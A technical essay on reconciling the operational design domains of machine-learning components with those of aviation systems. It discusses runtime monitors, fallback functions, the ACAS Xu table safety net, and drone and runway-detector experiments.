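Engineers can determine whether data cover a written domain, at least for a model with a few numerical inputs. They would agree on the grid before collecting the data, justify every excluded combination, and fill every remaining cell. An independent team would then split some cells into smaller ones and test again. If the model performed well in one part of a cell and badly in another, the original bins were too large. For VerticalCAS, this process mostly requires computing time. For a camera model, it also requires a convincing way to produce images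 for every cell, and many of the conditions that matter have no natural bins.

Trial operation cannot prove that the list of parameters is complete, but a good trial has a fair chance of revealing a missing one. Developers would operate the system in new places and seasons and record many quantities that the ODD leaves out, such as air temperature, aircraft weight or the age of the camera. They would then compare situations from the same cell and check whether the model's errors vary with any of these quantities. If errors in one cell happened mostly on hot days, temperature would belong on the list.

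If the trial found nothing, it would still put an upper limit on how often such surprises occur. After n independent hours without one, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. The usual target for failures at the severity associated with assurance level C is about one in 100,000 flight hours, so a trial would need about 300,000 hours without a surprise. A fleet in service can reach that, but the target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, which would require about three billion hours. The limit also applies only to the kind of flying done in the trial, so 300,000 hours with passenger aircraft would not have revealed the problem with freighters.

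## What to do where the model's domain is smaller than the system's

When a trial shows that a model does not work in conditions where its system must operate, engineers can build a more reliable model, reduce the scope in which the system may use it, or provide another function that does the same job to nearly the same standard. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes these options for aircraft.

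Improving the model works when the gap comes from missing data. More recordings might extend the take-off model below sea level, but training can't make a camera see through dense fog. Narrowing the system's domain is usually quicker, and the runway detector's developers did this when they restricted landings to clear daylight. The system still needs a fallback, because fog can form during an approach that began in sunshine. An aircraft can't stop and wait as a shuttle can, because it has to keep flying until someone lands it.

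If a conventional function can do the job, as the third option assumes, why use a learned model at all? Sometimes the conventional function is too slow, too large or good enough only for a short time. Often no such function exists, as with recognising pedestrians in a picture.

### The condition that has to hold

Let D be the system-level ODD, M the conditions in which the model meets its requirements, and F the conditions in which the fallback meets them. The domains fit together if every condition in D belongs to M or F:

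D ⊆ M ∪ F.

Narrowing the system's domain shrinks D, improving the model enlarges M, and adding another function enlarges F. The system must also notice in time that it is about to leave M:

time to detect + time to switch ≤ time until the system leaves M.

Suppose the factory shuttle's camera detector works down to a visibility of 20 metres, while the shuttle's ODD goes down to 10. A radar covers the range between, but it detects people only up to 15 metres away, so the shuttle can rely on it only at speeds up to 6.5 metres per second. The shuttle approaches a fog bank at 7.5 metres per second, and visibility falls by 5 metres every second. The monitor takes one second to detect the change, and slowing down takes another 0.4 seconds. Visibility drops by 7 metres in that time, so the monitor's threshold has to be 27 metres, not 20. If the fog stops thickening at 22 metres, the shuttle will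 slow down unnecessarily.

Reacting early requires prediction. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the boundary, spaced far enough apart for a pilot to act. They also point out that the ASTM standard practice for such switches, F3269, leaves the thresholds to the designer. A single threshold would make the shuttle switch back and forth if visibility hovers around 27 metres, so designers also have to decide whether and when the model may take over again.

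### Contracts between components

Engineers can write all this as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a component satisfies it if G holds whenever A holds. When A is false, nothing the component does can violate the contract. For example, if a detector's contract assumes visibility of at least 20 metres and guarantees that the detector finds pedestrians, the detector can miss every pedestrian when visibility is 15 metres and still satisfy the contract.

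Each assumption therefore creates work for the constituent's designers. They have to meet two requirements that Kaakai and colleagues state for inputs inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's: the model shall not receive these inputs, and the constituent shall receive and process them.

Learned models fit this scheme imperfectly because their guarantees are averages, which depend on how often each condition occurs. A detector's contract must therefore assume how often fog occurs, as well as which visibilities are possible. A monitor needs many inputs to detect that the assumption about frequency has failed.

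### Three models in a row

Gaps accumulate when several models depend on one another. Suppose a landing system uses one model to find the runway, another to find its corners and a third to check that the surface is clear. The landing needs all three, and each is valid for 95 per cent of operating time.

If the three gaps always occur together, the chain is valid for 95 per cent of the time. If they never overlap, it loses 5 per cent three times and is valid for 85 per cent. If they are independent, the figure is

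0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or 85.7 per cent.

The gaps of camera models probably overlap a good deal, since fog affects all of them, but if the gaps were independent, the fallback would be in use for one hour in seven. A function used that often needs nearly as much evidence as the main system, and engineers who think of it as an emergency measure will probably underestimate the work.

Overlap between the gaps has the opposite effect when three models do the same job and any one of them is enough. The system is then uncovered 0.0125 per cent of the time (0.05³) if the gaps are independent, but 5 per cent of the time if they are identical.

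These percentages are shares of operating time, which can differ greatly from shares of the domain. The take-off model, for example, leaves out the strip below sea level. An airline that never flies to a low-lying airport would spend no time in that strip, while one based at Schiphol would begin flights there every day.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

Kaakai and colleagues list architectural options according to where an input lies. They present these as examples, not as a complete catalogue.

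| Gap | Options |
|---|---|
| Known inputs on which the model does poorly | Detect them and switch; filter or replace the input |
| Regions of the model's domain where it does poorly on new inputs | Monitor for these regions and for drift; route the input to another function; limit or replace the output |
| Values at the limits of the model's domain | Monitor extreme values; keep the aircraft within its envelope |
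| Inputs inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's | Filter them before the model; detect out-of-distribution inputs; route to another function |
| Inputs outside the constituent's domain | Filter them before the constituent; route to a function without machine learning |
| Novelty data, which depend on an unlisted condition | Limit the output and switch if it exceeds the limit |
| Wrong values that look ordinary | Cross-check against a different kind of input |

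In the take-off example, an aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 500 feet below sea level is in the fourth row. The constituent's pre-processing has to keep this input away from the model, and another part of the constituent, perhaps a conventional formula, has to supply the answer. At Mach 0.45 the aircraft is also outside the constituent's domain, so the surrounding subsystem has to handle it. Each time an input falls outside a layer's domain, responsibility passes to the layer above, and ultimately to the pilot.

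A filter that discards an input protects the model from conditions it was not designed for, but leaves the task undone. Suppressing an implausible output also leaves the task undone. Only switching to another function enlarges F, so a design that merely filters satisfies the model's contract but leaves part of the system's domain uncovered.

The other function can itself be learned. A system by He and Schumann combines a runtime monitor with a network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. According to Torens and colleagues, the system switches to a different network or to a traditional controller when performance degrades. A second network helps only in conditions that it can handle and the first cannot.

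### Tables behind a neural network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis, is the clearest case of a fallback that fills the gap. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the advisory in tables that take up about 4 gigabytes. Before Damour and colleagues wrote *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), other researchers had compressed the tables into 45 neural networks. The paper gives their size as 150 megabytes, while a presentation by Pagetti (2023) gives it as 3 megabytes. But the networks do not always give the same advice as the tables.

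Damour and colleagues kept small networks and added back the parts of the tables that the networks reproduce badly. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is normally a mistake but is acceptable here because the tables define the right answer everywhere and the aim is to memorise them.

They then divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are entries in the tables. For each box b, they tried to prove that

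N(b) ⊆ T(b),

where N(b) contains every piece of advice the networks can give inside the box and T(b) contains the advice the tables give there. A fast program settled the easy boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and slower tools took two to three days over the rest. The boxes that failed form the "safety net". In flight, a checking module works out which box the encounter is in, then consults the tables' extract if the box is on the list and the networks if it is not.

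The list for their own networks takes up about 4 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, it covers roughly 170 of the 304,000 boxes, or less than 0.06 per cent. For the earlier network design, the list takes up 974 kilobytes and covers about 13 per cent of the boxes. Better training made the fallback more than 200 times smaller, so improving the model and adding another function can work together.

The proof covers only the case where the two aircraft fly at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues fixed these speeds because they consider them the worst case most of the time. With variable speeds there are 121 times as many boxes, about 36.8 million. If the same share of them failed, the list would still fit in a megabyte, but the slow proofs would take about 240 days on one computer at the same rate.

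Another limit is that the check covers each piece of advice separately. In about 13 per cent of boxes, the tables give more than one answer, so the networks can pass the check and still give different advice from the tables. Each piece of advice may be acceptable by itself, but a series of them over an encounter may not be. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters for an early prototype of the compressed system, without a safety net, and found it unsafe. Damour and colleagues planned a similar analysis of their hybrid.

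*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes a related safety net developed at DLR for openCAS, an open-source version of ACAS X. The safety net stores only the points at which the networks are known to fail, in a general format that engineers could use for other small networks.

The approach depends on two advantages that a camera model lacks. The tables give the correct output for every input, so engineers can find the gap before the first flight. The inputs are a few measured numbers, so the checking module can immediately detect whether the aircraft is in the gap.

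### Watching the conditions or the inputs

For a camera model, engineers have to detect during operation when conditions are inside the system's domain but outside the model's. One kind of runtime monitor checks the system's conditions, such as altitude, speed and position, against the written ODD. Another checks whether the model's inputs resemble the training data.

A monitor of system conditions applies rules that a reviewer can read and verify. It can often give early warning, since a flight plan shows when the aircraft will descend below a given altitude. But it needs a sensor for every condition, and it cannot see a dirty lens. A monitor of inputs sees whatever reaches the model, although only once it has arrived, and its limits come from the training data. (For a model with a few numerical inputs, the affinity score derived from recorded data could do this job.)

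In the guidance that Torens and colleagues quote, EASA asks for both kinds, along with monitoring of outputs. The guidance is not yet binding. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period on the first proposed regulations had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

Torens and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Before such a taxi lands, a detector checks the camera image for people on the landing site. The system and the detector had different domains:

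| | System (OD) | Detector (constituent-level ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The team chose the detector's ranges from the available training data and engineering judgement. Multiplied together, these ranges cover only about 4 per cent of the system's box.

In October 2022 the drone made twelve flights over an airfield at Cochstedt in Germany, most of them with mannequins on the ground. The team varied altitude, speed and camera angle, and deliberately went outside the detector's ODD on several flights. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them by hand. Across all conditions, 74 per cent of the detections were correct and the detector found 51 per cent of the mannequins. Inside its ODD, these figures were 96 and 87 per cent.

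This is good evidence that the written domain separates easy conditions from hard ones, but weak evidence for the exact limits. One flight was at 80 metres and none was planned between 40 and 80, so the upper limit could just as well be 60 metres as 50. A detector that misses 13 per cent of people in favourable conditions is also far from good enough to clear a landing, unless repeated views of the same scene reveal most of the people it missed.

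On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. The planned altitude, speed and angle were within the detector's ODD, so a monitor of those conditions would not have detected a problem. The input monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (used as a substitute for contrast) and the share of the image made up of edges. The first three hardly changed. The edge share was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the images used for comparison, which makes this kind of blur easy to detect.

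The design meets the coverage condition only by relying on the pilot. A landing air taxi must pass through the last 20 metres, where the detector is outside its ODD. When a monitor detects a violation, a warning light comes on and the pilot, who always sees the camera picture, takes over. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, and the results include no test of whether a pilot would react in time.

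### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues compared the two levels on a larger set of images and added a third kind of monitor, which looks inside the model. Their "out-of-model-scope" monitoring is meant to detect when the model is making a mistake, even on a familiar kind of input.

They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images from the LARD dataset, all from inside the landing cone, and put the three monitors in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, which are assumed to come from other sensors, against the cone. The out-of-distribution monitor measures the same four image properties as the DLR team's and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. For correct detections, the third monitor records the values in the network's last layer before the output and encloses them in boxes. It then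 rejects any detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. This happened in 20.2 per cent of images. The paper gives the rejected errors and the false alarms as shares of all images. Converted into shares of the images on which the detector was wrong or right, they look like this:

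| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Of the three monitors, only the one that looks inside the model did clearly better than chance. The first two hardly distinguish images the detector got wrong from those it got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch about half of the errors. But monitors that rejected images at random would complement each other too, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The detector was still wrong in about 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted.

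The figures also show how often the two levels disagree. The following shares come from the paper's rounded results, so they are approximate:

| Result of the checks | Share of images | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 65% | 20% |
| Failed only the ODD check | 16% | 21% |
| Failed only the out-of-distribution check | 14% | 19% |
| Failed both | 5% | 28% |

About 30 per cent of the images passed one check and failed the other. The detector was no more reliable on images that passed both than on images that failed one. It did worse on those that failed both, but there were only about a hundred of them.

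This comparison is a little unfair because the ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which developers have evidence, not to predict errors. The safety case has to treat a correct detection outside those conditions as luck. The monitor also rejected 20 per cent of the good images, partly because the dataset includes many positions outside the cone. On a normal approach, an aircraft would stay inside the cone and the monitor would not raise an alert.

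In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues distorted the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, at three levels each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the distortions. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with strong noise, and the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of these images. The monitor inside the model caught only 6 per cent of those errors, which suggests that the noise had disturbed the values that monitor relies on.

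In the thickest artificial fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95 per cent of images, although the detector was still right in 71 per cent. The monitor did worst on medium-strength frosted blur, where the detector was wrong in 39 per cent of images. It caught 16 per cent of these errors but rejected 22 per cent of the images the detector had handled correctly, so its rejections were worse than random.

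With all three monitors and no distortion, the system tested by Dario and colleagues (2026) rejected about 41 per cent of images. They consider this loss of availability too high for deployment in safety-critical systems. Their monitors are deliberately simple, and better ones might do much better. In the reconciliation condition, a monitor with many false alarms shrinks M, because the system can no longer use the model in some conditions that the model handles well. The fallback then has to cover those conditions.

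### What would settle which level to monitor

Recordings from the intended operation could show which monitor catches the most errors in a particular system. Developers would run every monitor without letting any intervene, and have people label the model's errors afterwards. They would adjust the thresholds so that each monitor rejected the same share of normal operation, say 1 per cent, and compare how many errors each caught.

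Inputs that pass one check and fail the other are the most informative. If the model is much worse on inputs that fail only the input check, the system needs a monitor on the model's inputs. If it is much worse on inputs that fail only the check of system conditions, the image properties being checked don't capture something that altitude or position reveals. The runway study shows neither pattern. To distinguish error rates of 20 and 25 per cent reliably, developers would need about 1,100 independent approaches in each group, and the study's 2,212 test images came from only 79 runways. A detector good enough for service would make far fewer errors, so distinguishing the groups could take many more approaches.

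Developers would also have to record how long before each error the warning came. A monitor that catches every blurred image helps little if the pilot needs ten seconds to take over and the blur appears five seconds before touchdown. A weaker monitor of weather and position might then be more useful, because it could prevent the approach from starting.

The answer may well differ between conditions: altitude might be checked at the system level, and dirt on the lens at the input. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe work at DLR that would make such comparisons easier. They plan to write the ODD once, in the OpenODD format from road transport, and use the same file both to generate test scenarios at the edges of the domain and to run the monitor. They have not yet published results.
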